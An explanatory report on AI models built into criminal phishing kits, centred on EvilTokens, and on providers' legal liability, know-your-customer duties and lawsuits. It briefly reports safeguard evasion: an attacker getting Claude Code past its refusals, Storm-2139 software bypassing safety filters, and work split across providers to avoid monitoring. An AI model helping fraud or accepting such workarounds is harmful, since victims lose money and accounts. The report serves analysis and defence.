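# Liability and know-your-customer duties for AI providers whose agents are resold in criminal kits

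## How AI agents get into criminal kits

A criminal kit is software or an online service that its maker sells or rents to people who commit the crimes themselves. Kits for phishing, which means tricking people into giving up access to their accounts, were an established trade long before modern AI. Since 2023, kit sellers have added AI models to their products, at first to write more convincing messages and more recently to read stolen mail, pick out people worth defrauding and carry out parts of an attack. Few sellers train their own model. Most use one that a legitimate company built, and in most documented cases a legitimate company also runs it.

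Lawyers and regulators have begun to ask what an AI provider owes to people harmed by a kit that includes its agent. Several existing rules might apply. Criminal law punishes those who knowingly help a crime. Negligence law makes careless companies pay for harm they should have foreseen. Banks have a know-your-customer (KYC) duty to establish who a customer is, judge the risk the customer poses and keep both up to date. Whether any of these rules fits an AI company depends on facts such as whose name was on the account, whose computers ran the model and how much of the crime passed through them.

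### The chain from developer to victim

The chain starts with a developer, the company that trained the model. A host runs a model on its own computers and sells access to it. OpenAI and Anthropic do both jobs for their own models, while other hosts run models that somebody else trained. Any developer or host that sells access is a provider. A reseller buys access and sells it on, sometimes under contract and sometimes without the provider's knowledge. The kit seller builds the model into a criminal product, and the kit buyer uses that product to attack victims, who usually don't know that an AI model was involved.

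A criminal kit reaches an AI model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The kit sends the provider text and an API key, a secret code that ties the request to a paying account. The provider's computers check the key, run the model on the text, return the answer and bill the account. The key identifies only the account, so anyone with a copy can make requests that are charged to the account holder and appear to the provider under the account holder's name.

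Users can reach a hosted model only through a provider's computers, so the provider can read their requests and refuse them. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or "weights", of an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama. A person with suitable hardware can run such a model privately, without any provider seeing the requests. Large models need expensive machines, though, so many users of open-weight models rent access from a host through an API, as they would with a hosted model. The host can then see the traffic, but the model's developer cannot.

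### EvilTokens

The phishing service EvilTokens launched in February 2026, and Microsoft took it down under a court order that September. Its public record is unusually full because several security companies examined it while it was running, and the takedown added payment records and a customer count.

EvilTokens buyers joined through the messaging app Telegram and paid $1,500 to start, then $500 a month, according to *Microsoft and partners disrupt EvilTokens, a comprehensive cybercrime service for financial fraud* (Kapko, 2026). *What is EvilTokens?* (Morag, 2026) explains that the monthly fee kept buyers' phishing links working and came with tutorials, onboarding and customer support.

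An attack began with an email disguised as, for example, an invoice or a shared file. In *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*, Greig (2026) counts 44 such themes. The email led the victim to enter a short code on a genuine Microsoft sign-in page. Microsoft offers this kind of sign-in for devices on which typing a password is awkward, such as televisions and printers. The device shows a code, and its owner approves the sign-in from a computer or phone. In these attacks, the code belonged to the attacker's own session, so a victim who entered it and passed every security check let the attacker in. The attacker never needed the password. A Microsoft report published before the takedown had named EvilTokens as a key driver of large-scale abuse of this sign-in method.

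Cisco Talos' *ARToken inside an EvilTokens affiliate panel targeting Microsoft 365* describes two emails sent on 20 April 2026 to accounts-payable staff at an American life-sciences company. Both were written as if from an accounts contact at a real Wisconsin contractor and asked when some outstanding invoices would be paid. They came from the operation behind a control panel called ARToken, which shares infrastructure and software design with EvilTokens. The supply chain may therefore include an extra step, in which the original kit seller supplies affiliates who run panels under other brands.

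The service used AI mainly after the break-in. Sekoia, a French security company, analysed this part of the service in March 2026, and Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes what each model did. Two of Meta's Llama models ran at Groq, an American company that hosts open-weight models and is unrelated to xAI's Grok model. The smaller, Llama 3.1 8B, read up to 5,000 of the victim's emails in batches of 250 and extracted account numbers, transfer amounts, payment deadlines and reporting lines. The larger, Llama 3.3 70B, combined these findings, scored how promising the victim was for fraud and drafted messages in the victim's own style. GPT-4o-mini, a small model trained and hosted by OpenAI, translated stolen mail for buyers who could not read it. Cisco Talos, citing Sekoia, reports that the buyer received three tailored fraud scenarios for each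 mailbox. Devendorf's *EvilTokens* (2026), written for the email-security company Abnormal, also identifies Llama as the model that summarised the mail.

Because the work was split this way, OpenAI would have seen somebody translating business correspondence, while Groq would have seen the requests to profile a victim and draft the fraud. Check Point Research infers from the design that the split was deliberate, to keep the riskiest work off the more closely monitored service. That may be right, but price also explains part of the split, since the small Llama model can process thousands of emails cheaply.

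Buyers also had a chatbot, which did in minutes work that used to take a criminal days or weeks. Greig lists preset questions buyers could use to find discussions of wire transfers, locate vendor invoices and get suggestions for the best people to impersonate.

Microsoft linked EvilTokens to more than 12,000 inboxes at over 10,000 organisations, and estimated that about 1,000 criminals used it. The losses are much harder to measure. Kapko reports that Microsoft could connect 13 FBI complaints to the service, with losses of about $1.7 million in total, or $130,000 each, which Microsoft calls a conservative figure. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, traced about $1.1 million in payments to the operators, in more than 1,000 deposits up to June 2026. If the known losses were the total, the buyers as a group would barely have earned back their fees, so the true total must be much higher. The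 security company Huntress found 344 organisations hit in one 16-day wave, and Sekoia documented over 1,000 phishing pages. These counts measure different things, and Morag warns against adding such figures into one total.

Microsoft sued in a US federal court together with Health-ISAC, a non-profit through which health organisations share security warnings. On 15 September 2026, under a court order, Microsoft and its partners seized 50 websites and disabled the domains behind them. Kapko puts the number of domains at more than 175, and Greig at 150. Three days later London's Metropolitan Police arrested two men, aged 32 and 38, on suspicion of making articles for use in fraud and of money laundering, and later released them on bail. Microsoft describes the two as the primary operators. Its court filings, still under seal a week after the seizure, refer to five more people whom it has not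 identified.

Public exposure alone had done much less. Sekoia published its analysis in March, and the sellers stayed online and kept adding AI features through April.

Meta developed the Llama models and Groq hosted them, OpenAI both developed and hosted GPT-4o-mini, and the two arrested men are the alleged kit sellers. OpenAI helped with the takedown. Microsoft told Greig that the service had used several AI models but would not name the other AI platforms. Check Point Research and Cisco Talos identify the models and where they ran, but neither identifies who held the accounts. The alleged kit sellers may have been customers of Groq and OpenAI, or they may have been using another business's keys at its expense. A court deciding what either company should have known about its customer would first want to establish who that customer was.

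### Five routes to a model

Kit sellers can get access to a model in five ways, which differ in whose name the provider sees and who can cut off the kit's access.

| Route | Whose account carries the requests | Who can cut the kit off |
|---|---|---|
| Account in the kit seller's name | The kit seller's, under a real or false identity | The provider |
| Stolen keys | An innocent customer's | The provider, or the customer who cancels the key |
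| Unauthorised reseller | The reseller's, or that of people the reseller has robbed | The reseller, or a provider that traces the reseller's accounts |
| Host running open weights | A customer of the host; the developer has no account to look at | The host, until the seller takes the same model to another host |
| Self-hosted weights | Nobody's | Only whoever supplies the computers or the connection |

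The rows can overlap. A stolen key may give access to an account at a company that hosts open-weight models, and EvilTokens may be an example of this overlap.

A kit seller can get access to a model by opening an account with an AI provider. The original WormGPT appeared in 2023 and closed that August, after the journalist Brian Krebs wrote about the man behind it, and other sellers then took up the name. In *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, Cato Networks (2025) examined two of these successors, both chatbots on Telegram, and concluded from their answers that one ran on xAI's Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. In the Grok version, the seller's program sends the buyer's question to xAI with some standing instructions and returns the reply, so the seller needs a working account but no hardware or expertise in AI. The most natural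 reading is that the seller signed up for the account, but Cato's evidence shows only which model was answering and would also fit a stolen key.

**Stolen keys.** Programmers often keep API keys in plain configuration files, and those files leak. According to Check Point Research, a criminal operation called Bissa Scanner has been breaking into websites since September 2025, with more than 900 confirmed break-ins, and collecting these files. It looked specifically for keys to AI services, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Groq, Mistral and DeepSeek. Check Point Research thinks criminals probably intend to use the keys to run attacks, which would then be traced to the legitimate account holders. In October 2026, the security-ratings company Bitsight reported an autonomous hacking tool that ran on stolen keys, so the owners of those keys were in effect paying for the attacks.

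A customer check at sign-up does not catch someone who steals an account, because the genuine account holder would pass it. A change in how the account behaves can reveal the thief.

A kit seller can buy access to an AI model from an unauthorised reseller. Some resellers are lawful businesses, such as OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models through a single account. Others operate in a grey and black market, where they offer well-known models below the official price. Okta, which makes identity-management software, is among the companies that have documented this market. Sellers can easily offer a discount when their access is stolen. Sysdig's *LLMjacking* (2024) describes intruders who used stolen cloud credentials to reach hosted models and put a relay server in front of them, which lets many paying customers share the access without seeing the credentials. Sysdig estimated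 that this could cost the owner of the credentials more than $46,000 a day. The lawsuit against the network known as Storm-2139 also concerns a resale business. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* describes an amended complaint in that suit, which names the people accused of developing the network's tools. When a kit seller buys from such a reseller, the provider's customer records show only the reseller or the reseller's victims.

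Some kits run on open-weight models served by a hosting company, and EvilTokens is the documented case. It used Meta's Llama models hosted by Groq, so only Groq could see the requests. Groq could close an account, but many hosts offer the same models, and a seller who loses one account can move the kit to another host by changing little more than the address and key. A seller who depends on Grok or GPT-4o-mini has to regain access from the same company or go through someone who already has it.

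There is less evidence that criminal kits run on self-hosted weights. The seller of the first WormGPT said he had built it on GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, and had trained it further for his purpose. If so, he needed to run his own copy somewhere, but this rests on his word. The Mixtral version that Cato examined might be a second example, but knowing which weights produced an answer does not reveal whose computers they run on. Check Point Research found members of criminal forums advising one another to run open-weight models themselves to escape monitoring. This is technically possible. In August 2025 the security company ESET found PromptLock, ransomware that used an open-weight OpenAI model, run through a program for private use, to write its malicious code on the spot. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University.

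### Chatbots, pipelines and agents

These products are three different kinds of software, and a provider would see something different in each. Press reports tend to call them all "AI agents" or "criminal chatbots."

A wrapper is a chatbot that runs on someone else's model. The buyer types a question, the model answers, and the buyer decides what to do next. Both WormGPT variants that Cato studied are wrappers. The model's provider receives single questions, some of them plainly criminal, from an account used by many people it doesn't see.

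In a pipeline, a programmer fixes the steps in advance and the model fills in each one. Researchers have described EvilTokens as a pipeline with a chatbot attached. For every victim, its software fetched the mail, sent it off in batches, asked for a score and asked for drafts, always in that order. The host therefore receives the same instructions repeatedly with different people's mail, a pattern it could look for. The researchers' description may already be out of date, because the sellers kept adding features, and Morag notes that only the sellers vouch for some of the newer ones.

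An agent is a program in which the model chooses the steps and carries them out with tools such as a mailbox, a browser or a code runner. In the clearest criminal example, which did not involve a kit, one person broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026 with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can run commands on a computer. Researchers recovered the records from the attacker's servers, and Check Point Research reports that 1,088 human instructions led to 5,317 commands by the agent over 34 sessions, about five per instruction. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 analysed the stolen data, and the attacker used its analysis to set the agent's next tasks. Claude refused at first, but the attacker found a way round the refusals.

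Bissa Scanner's operators also used Claude Code and another agent program, OpenClaw, mostly to understand and fix their scanner's code and to rank the break-ins by value. They reached Claude through Anthropic's standard API, and Check Point Research found no sign that they had needed to bypass its safeguards. Much of what they asked for was ordinary programming and would have looked that way.

Criminals have also begun using packaged agents. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, a ready-made offensive security framework, to search the code-sharing site GitHub for credentials that programmers had left exposed. Agents then used those credentials to act inside the organisations they belonged to. This case and the autonomous tool that Bitsight found running on stolen keys are the closest examples of the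 agent-in-a-kit that worries regulators. The best-documented criminal agent was still not part of a kit, and the best-documented kit is not an agent. But kits and agents are plainly converging, and a legal rule that takes years to draft will have to cover the two combined.

An agent is probably the hardest of the three for a provider to recognise. Each step may be a harmless-looking request, such as reading a file or listing the machines on a network, and the crime is visible only in the sequence. An agent also produces far more traffic for each human decision, so the provider has more to examine and less time to do so before the harm is done.

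### How the market has changed

*Malla* (Lin, Cui, Liao and Wang, 2024), the first systematic measurement of this market, describes a small-scale trade. The researchers collected 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums in roughly the first year after ChatGPT's release. They also searched Poe and FlowGPT, two public platforms where anyone can publish a chatbot built on somebody else's model. They identified 212 malicious services, of which only 14 came from the underground listings and the other 198 from the public platforms. The researchers tested some of these services and found that their ability to write malicious code, phishing emails and phishing pages varied widely.

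The study also traced the services to only eight underlying models. Most were hosted models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the rest were open-weight models altered to remove their restrictions. Nearly every service was a wrapper around one of these models, to which the seller had added a set of instructions. The study recovered 182 such sets. The sums involved were small, with the seller of WormGPT receiving about $28,000 over two months.

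Those numbers are now out of date, and they partly reflected where the researchers looked, since public chatbot platforms are easier to search than closed Telegram channels. Coinbase traced $1.1 million to a single kit, EvilTokens, in about five months, some forty times as much. The product had changed too. In the spring of 2026 Check Point Research found buyers paying for platforms on which the seller had already chosen the models, written the instructions and attached the means of delivery. Buyers of the 2023 services had to know what to ask, but an EvilTokens buyer didn't need to know anything about AI.

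The same survey found that less skilled forum members were still debating whether to use commercial models, specialised criminal services or open-weight models on their own machines. More capable groups were already combining them, using commercial models for most work and open or unrestricted ones where a commercial provider refused. Thieves had also begun to seek out AI keys alongside passwords and payment details.

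All of these findings are biased towards routes that run through an AI provider. According to Check Point Research, every operation it documented came to light because the attackers made mistakes in securing their own systems or because an AI provider's monitoring caught them. Victims' defences exposed none of them. No provider monitors a careful criminal who self-hosts a model, and one who uses a stolen key looks to the provider like the key's owner. The small number of confirmed self-hosted cases is therefore weak evidence that self-hosting is rare.

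## When a provider is liable for helping a customer's crime

A person can be legally responsible for a crime that somebody else committed, which lawyers call accessory liability. In American criminal law it is usually called aiding and abetting, and anyone who aids a federal crime faces the same punishment as the person who committed it. Civil courts apply similar rules when a victim sues a helper for damages, and in copyright, patent and trademark cases they call this contributory liability. Every version requires that somebody else committed a wrong and that the helper assisted with a guilty state of mind.

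EvilTokens buyers broke into mailboxes and used them for fraud, so the wrong is easy to show. The help is nearly as easy to show, because hosted models read the mail and drafted the messages. The provider's state of mind is harder to show, and most of the case law is about it.

### What the helper must know or want

The strictest standard is intent, meaning that the helper wants the crime to succeed. In 1938 the American judge Learned Hand wrote that a helper must take part in a crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about", and the U.S. Supreme Court quoted him again in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc., et al. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). A host that took a share of a kit's proceeds would meet that standard.

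Actual knowledge is a lower standard. A company meets it when its staff know that a particular customer is committing fraud and keep serving that customer for the money, even if they regret it. Whether this is enough for liability depends on the kind of case, and American courts do not all agree.

Courts often treat wilful blindness as knowledge. Under the test from *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it (Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*). A host that told its fraud team to stop opening reports about a big customer would probably meet this test, but one that never hired a fraud team probably would not, because *Global-Tech* requires more than carelessness or recklessness.

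General awareness is the vaguest of these states of mind. It comes from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which a federal appeals court in Washington held a burglar's partner liable for a killing he committed during a break-in. She had kept his accounts and typed his letters but was not at the house. The court found that she knew she was playing a part in some unlawful enterprise. That alone would not have made her liable, but the court also found that she had knowingly given the enterprise substantial help and that violence was a foreseeable result.

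### Three Supreme Court decisions

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub, in which a gunman killed 39 people for the terrorist group ISIS. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under the Antiterrorism Act, which allows claims against anyone who aids an act of international terrorism by knowingly providing substantial assistance. They alleged that the companies knew ISIS supporters used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and removed too little ISIS content. All nine justices rejected the claim, reasoning that the companies had offered the same service to everyone and then "stood back and watched".

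The law firm Paul, Weiss (2023) explains that the Court weighed how much the defendant knew together with how substantial its help was, so a weak showing on one requires a stronger showing on the other. The platforms knew generally that ISIS was among their users, but they gave it only the services they gave everyone else. The Court left room for a different result where a supplier provides routine services in an unusual way, or sells goods so dangerous that supplying them to a terrorist group would itself amount to help. A plaintiff could argue that an AI model able to run an intrusion is that dangerous, but this would be harder to argue about the small, cheap models in EvilTokens, which summarised and translated mail.

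*Taamneh* did not settle exactly what mental state a plaintiff must prove. The justices referred lower courts to the older common-law cases, which Mentzer (2025, *Columbia Law Review*) thinks have rarely been clear either.

Two years later the Court decided a suit by the Mexican government against seven American gun makers. The makers sell to distributors, who sell to dealers, who sell to the public. Mexico alleged that a small minority of dealers made most of the sales that armed its drug cartels, and that the makers knew which dealers and kept supplying them to protect their profits. A federal statute blocks most lawsuits against gun makers over crimes committed with their guns, with an exception for makers who knowingly break gun-sale laws. To use that exception, Mexico had to show that the makers had aided and abetted the dealers' illegal sales.

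The Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's suit against American gun makers. Justice Kagan wrote that aiding and abetting requires an affirmative act and an intention to make the crime succeed. Courts usually tie it to specific crimes, and a plaintiff alleging help with a whole class of crimes must show much deeper involvement. Mexico had not identified any bad dealers or particular sales, or explained how makers who sold only to distributors would learn which dealers were crooked. Kagan added that failing to police dealers seldom counts as help unless the company had an independent duty to act.

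An AI host that leaves a reported account open has arguably only failed to act if it has no legal duty to close the account. If a legislature required hosts to close such accounts, a plaintiff could argue that leaving one open was a form of help.

Kagan contrasted the gun makers with the defendant in *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), a mail-order pharmacy that supplied a small-town doctor with morphine. A typical doctor bought 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, while this one bought 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much of the drug. The pharmacy offered him discounts, pressed him to buy more, and carried on after warnings from law enforcement. The Court upheld its conviction, inferring from the quantities that it knew what the doctor was doing and from its sales methods that it wanted him to continue.

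*Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on 25 March 2026, is closer to the position of an AI host because Cox, an internet provider, had received warnings about particular customers. In 2013 and 2014, record companies and their agents sent Cox more than 163,000 notices that subscribers were sharing music illegally. In those years Cox cut off 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

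All nine justices voted to reverse. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a company is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to use its service for that purpose. A copyright owner can prove this by showing that the company actively encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it, meaning the service has no other substantial use. Continuing to serve users the company knows are infringing is not enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) includes AI companies among the businesses that copyright owners will now find harder to sue.

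Ochoa thinks the majority missed the difference between a product and a service. The electronics maker in the leading 1984 case had no further dealings with buyers after selling them video recorders, so it could not know which of them would copy films unlawfully. An internet company deals with its subscribers every month and can stop serving them. An AI host has the same continuing relationship with its customers, and it can see far more than Cox could, because its computers process the full text of every request.

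Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have kept ordinary aiding and abetting as a third way of proving liability. In her view, a court can sometimes infer intent when a company acts knowing that harm is substantially certain to follow. The notices to Cox did not give it that knowledge, because each one identified only an internet connection, which a family, a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password or a whole student residence might be using.

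### Where the rules are looser

None of these decisions settles what happens when a fraud victim sues an AI host in state court. *Taamneh* concerned the terrorism statute, *Smith & Wesson* the federal criminal law of aiding and abetting, and *Cox* copyright. A fraud victim would more likely rely on state common law, which generally makes people liable for giving substantial help to conduct they know is wrongful. In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), a California appeals court held that ordinary banking services can count as substantial help if the bank actually knew they were assisting a specific wrong, even if it did not want the fraud to succeed. Defendants will cite *Taamneh* as a statement of the common law in every state, and some judges will accept that, but state courts do not have to follow it.

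Trademark law makes it even easier to hold a supplier liable. Under *Inwood v. Ives* (1982), a supplier is liable if it keeps supplying someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trademark. Ochoa observes that "reason to know" sounds like carelessness. The rest of the test closely matches the one the Court rejected for copyright in *Cox*, and Ochoa expects defendants to argue that *Cox* has undermined *Inwood* and courts to split on the question. Phishing kits routinely imitate well-known brands, and EvilTokens came with dozens of ready-made templates and landing pages. If a hosted model produced such pages, the owner of the copied brand might have a better claim against the host than the person who lost money would.

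### Three versions of EvilTokens' provider

Suppose the operators of EvilTokens had an ordinary paid account with the company that ran their model, and nobody had complained about the account. The company would almost certainly not be liable as an accessory. It sold the same access on the same terms to everyone, and a seller does not become an accomplice just by knowing that some of its customers are criminals.

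A victim's lawyer would reply that the requests themselves were incriminating, since they contained batches of stolen mail and an instruction to score the owner as a target for fraud. But nobody at the host may have read them, and courts judge what a company knew by what its people knew. An automated filter that flagged the account would complicate the defence. If the flags went into a log that nobody opened, the lawyer would have to show that somebody had chosen not to look. The rules therefore give companies a reason not to monitor their customers, because monitoring collects evidence of what the company knew.

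A security researcher might send the host a sample of the kit's instructions. If staff match the sample to an account and a manager leaves the account open because it pays well, federal prosecutors would still have difficulty convicting the host. Kagan wrote that even if the gun makers had known which dealers were crooked, it was "far from clear" that merely supplying them could ever count as aiding and abetting. If a court applied the *Cox* test in other fields, the host would escape liability under that test too.

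This host is still much more exposed to liability than the gun makers or Cox were. It deals with the criminal directly, and a victim could name the account and the frauds. The host's own computers produce each new draft, so its lawyers could not easily describe the case as mere inaction. Sotomayor's concern about the shared household connection also mostly does not apply, because a pipeline's requests are so repetitive that anyone who has identified the account knows what the next one will be for. The host would probably be liable under her approach, and very likely under the rule in *Casey*.

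The result could change if the company had only translated the stolen letters, because it could say more believably than the one that drafted the frauds that it had not understood what its customer was doing. It could also change if the sellers were using a stolen key, because a warned host would have less excuse for delay. The host could easily cancel the key and give the real customer a new one, whereas Cox could act only by disconnecting a household. Either way, a victim could recover only for help given after the warning, and would have to show that the fraud in question went through that account.

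The easiest case is a host that advertises to abusers. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), which *Cox* left standing, the makers of file-sharing software had courted former users of Napster, a service the courts had effectively shut down for helping people copy music. They had built no filters, and their advertising income rose with use. The Court found their unlawful purpose unmistakable, but cautioned that the lack of filters would not have been enough on its own. A host that promoted its models on fraud forums as the ones that never refuse would supply the same kind of evidence, and would also resemble the pharmacy in *Direct Sales*.

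Less blatant marketing is harder to judge. Mexico pointed to pistols with Spanish names and a portrait of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata, and the justices answered that such guns also appeal to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans. Similar reasoning would apply to an advertisement for "uncensored" models or for a service that keeps no logs, because novelists, security testers and people who value their privacy also want those things.

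In all three versions, the developer of an open-weight model is further from liability than the host. Meta did not deal with the kit's operators as customers, so its position resembles that of the video recorder's maker, and an accessory claim against it would need evidence that it had encouraged the crime.

### Offences of supplying the tool

Accessory liability depends on someone else's crime, but many countries also punish supplying the tool, even if no one has used it yet. Article 6 of the Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires member states to criminalise producing, selling or distributing a program designed or adapted primarily for breaking into computers, intercepting data or disrupting systems. The supplier must act intentionally and without right, and must intend the program to be used for these purposes. The article also covers passwords, access codes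 and similar data, and it exempts authorised security testing.

A kit seller fits this description closely. EvilTokens existed to get its buyers into other people's accounts, and its operators sold it for that purpose. A general-purpose model does not fit, because its developer designed it primarily for other things, even if many of its customers are criminals. The part about access codes describes resellers of stolen API keys. States that join the convention may opt out of much of Article 6, but they must still punish the sale of access codes.

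The United Kingdom implements the article through section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which goes further. It is an offence to make or supply an article intending it for a computer crime, and also to supply one "believing that it is likely" to be used for such a crime. An article can be any program or data in electronic form. There are two obstacles to using the second offence against a provider that has received a warning, even though that offence does not require the supplier to want the crime. First, access to a model on the provider's own computers is more naturally a service than an article, though a prosecutor could argue that each phishing page or script the model returns is an article the provider has supplied. Second, under official guidance, prosecutors should consider whether a product is on general commercial sale and has wide legitimate use, as hosted models plainly do.

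Section 3A and Article 6 both concern attacks on computers, so neither would cover a tool that only picked out promising victims and wrote lies to them. In the United Kingdom, the Fraud Act 2006 covers such a tool. It makes it a crime to make or supply an article knowing that it is designed for use in fraud, or intending it to be used that way. The Metropolitan Police arrested the two alleged EvilTokens operators on suspicion of making articles for use in fraud, which is the Act's wording. The choice makes practical sense because the maximum sentence is ten years, against two under section 3A.

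Section 45 of the Serious Crime Act 2007 is a more promising basis for holding a provider liable in English law. It makes it an offence to do something capable of assisting a crime while believing that the crime will be committed and that the act will assist it. The defendant need not act for the purpose of assisting the crime, and the crime need not take place. It is a defence to have acted reasonably in the circumstances. A host that kept serving an account after matching a warning to it would struggle to show this, while a host still investigating the warning would have a fair defence.

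### Whether a safe harbour applies

A provider that would otherwise be liable may be protected by a safe harbour, a rule that shields an intermediary from liability for what its users do. Some safe harbours have conditions. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a company that hosts users' files does not have to search for infringing material, but to keep its protection it must, among other things, remove such material once it learns of it and have a working policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers.

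Cox had lost this protection through its lax policy but still won, because the majority held that falling outside a safe harbour does not create liability. Sotomayor objected that internet companies now have little reason to meet the safe harbour's conditions. A legislature that offered AI hosts protection in return for checking their customers would face the same problem, because companies that are unlikely to be liable have little need for it.

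Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act (1996) bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. The protection stops if the service is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. The dispute about AI is over how that limit applies to text a model has written.

Those who think Section 230 does protect AI companies argue that a model writes only when someone asks it to, and that everything criminal about a forged payment request comes from the criminals. EvilTokens' operators supplied the instructions, and the names, the amounts and the victim's writing style came from stolen mail. Courts have protected search engines that automatically display extracts from other people's pages, and websites whose users put neutral tools to unlawful use.

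The opposing argument is that a search extract repeats words already on somebody's page, whereas the provider's model writes new text. Senator Ron Wyden, who co-wrote Section 230, has said that it does not cover generative AI. At the 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, the companion case to *Taamneh*, Justice Gorsuch suggested that a system which writes its own material goes beyond what the section protects. The Court resolved the case without deciding the scope of Section 230.

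The opponents probably have the better case on the drafted messages. However, much of what EvilTokens' models did was read mail and rank its owners as targets, and a claim about that work does not treat the host as a publisher. Section 230 also does not protect against federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims, so it would not block the trademark claim under *Inwood*.

A 2024 ruling against Meta is more useful on fraud than the best-known chatbot rulings of 2025. The Australian businessman Andrew Forrest had sued Meta over scam advertisements that used his likeness, alleging that Meta's own advertising software had helped to put them together, and a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. The 2025 chatbot rulings dealt with other issues. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of a mother's claims against Character Technologies, over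 her teenage son's suicide, go ahead. The company had argued that its chatbot's words were protected speech and had not relied on Section 230. The same month a Georgia judge rejected a radio host's libel claim against OpenAI under ordinary defamation rules.

The comparable rule in the European Union is Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA). It protects a company from liability for information it stores for a user if the company does not know of illegal activity or content, or acts quickly once it does. For protection against a claim for damages, the company must also have been unaware of facts that made the illegality apparent.

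It is doubtful whether running a model counts as storage. The preamble to the DSA gives cloud computing as an example of hosting, and a customer who uploads a modified model to a rented server is clearly storing it there. An ordinary API host can also argue that, like any cloud company, it handles the customer's text on the customer's instructions. But its main business is computation, and it may keep the text only briefly. The model's output is also not information the customer provided, and under the preamble the exemption does not cover information that comes from the host itself.

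In 2025, two German courts treated a chatbot's output as the company's own, in cases unrelated to crime. The Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim order against xAI over a false statement that Grok generated about the campaign group Campact. The Munich Regional Court held OpenAI, rather than the user who typed a simple request, responsible for song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced.

In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held in *Russmedia* that an online marketplace could not use the pre-DSA hosting exemption to avoid its duties under data-protection law. The operator had to identify advertisements containing sensitive personal data before publishing them, and to check that the advertiser was the person described or had that person's consent. EvilTokens fed thousands of stolen personal emails to its models, so European victims may have an argument under data-protection law that Article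 6 of the DSA does not defeat.

The dispute over the exemption matters less for accessory claims than it would for claims that don't require knowledge, such as negligence claims. A host that knows nothing is rarely an accessory under national law, and one that ignores a clear warning loses the exemption anyway.

### Who sues in practice

Providers have so far mostly appeared in these cases as plaintiffs. A kit's victims are scattered, while a provider has the logs, the money for lawyers and an injury of its own. It can also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute, which allows claims by anyone harmed by unauthorised access. According to Lawfare, a legal-analysis site, companies have used the act alongside trademark law to take over networks of hijacked computers.

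Microsoft applied this method to stolen AI access in the Storm-2139 case, which it filed in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024 against ten unidentified people. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud service. According to Masada's *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, the defendants collected customers' keys from public websites, built software to get round the safety filters, and resold the access with instructions for making prohibited images. Neowin's *Microsoft cracks down on global cybercrime network, Storm-2139, exploiting generative AI* divides the network into creators who wrote the tools, providers who modified and sold them, and users who made the images. This closely resembles the supply chain of a criminal kit, although the product was mostly sexual images of celebrities.

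Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed that February, named four people who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft had also traced a person in Illinois but dropped its claims against that person for the time being, in case criminal proceedings followed. It alleged that three of the users had obtained access without making anything its rules prohibited, but sued them anyway because using a stolen key was wrong in itself.

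Akin's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025) lists Microsoft's claims. Microsoft alleged computer fraud because the defendants used other people's keys, and a violation of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act because they bypassed technical protections. It added false designation of origin under trademark law, racketeering based on wire fraud and access-device fraud, and, under Virginia law, trespass to property and interference with contracts. It also alleged that each defendant had aided and abetted the others. None of the named defendants appeared to live in the United States, so Microsoft had to explain why a Virginia court could hear the case. Part of its answer was that the defendants had used .org and .net web addresses, and companies in Reston, Virginia, run the registries for both.

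The court granted a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which stop conduct while a case is pending but do not decide whether the defendants are liable. Under a court order, Microsoft also seized a website central to the operation and used it to gather evidence about who was behind the network and how it made money.

In a suit it brought in May 2026, Microsoft could claim breach of contract because the defendants had opened accounts themselves and accepted its terms. According to internetcases (2026), a law blog, they had set up more than 580 fraudulent customer accounts with a Microsoft service that issues digital certificates vouching for software, and had sold the certificates to people who used them to disguise malware. Microsoft also pleaded racketeering, computer fraud and trademark violations again. A provider could likewise add a contract claim when suing a kit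 seller who had signed up under a false name.

The legal basis of the EvilTokens suit is less clear because the filings were still sealed after the takedown and Greig does not name the statutes. The takedown was the Microsoft crime unit's fortieth court-authorized operation of this kind. A year earlier, the unit used a New York court order to seize 338 websites belonging to another phishing service, Microsoft (2025) reported. The suit therefore most likely rests on computer fraud and trademark claims, and a racketeering claim is a strong possibility because EvilTokens was a business with paying members.

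## Negligence and product liability for foreseeable misuse

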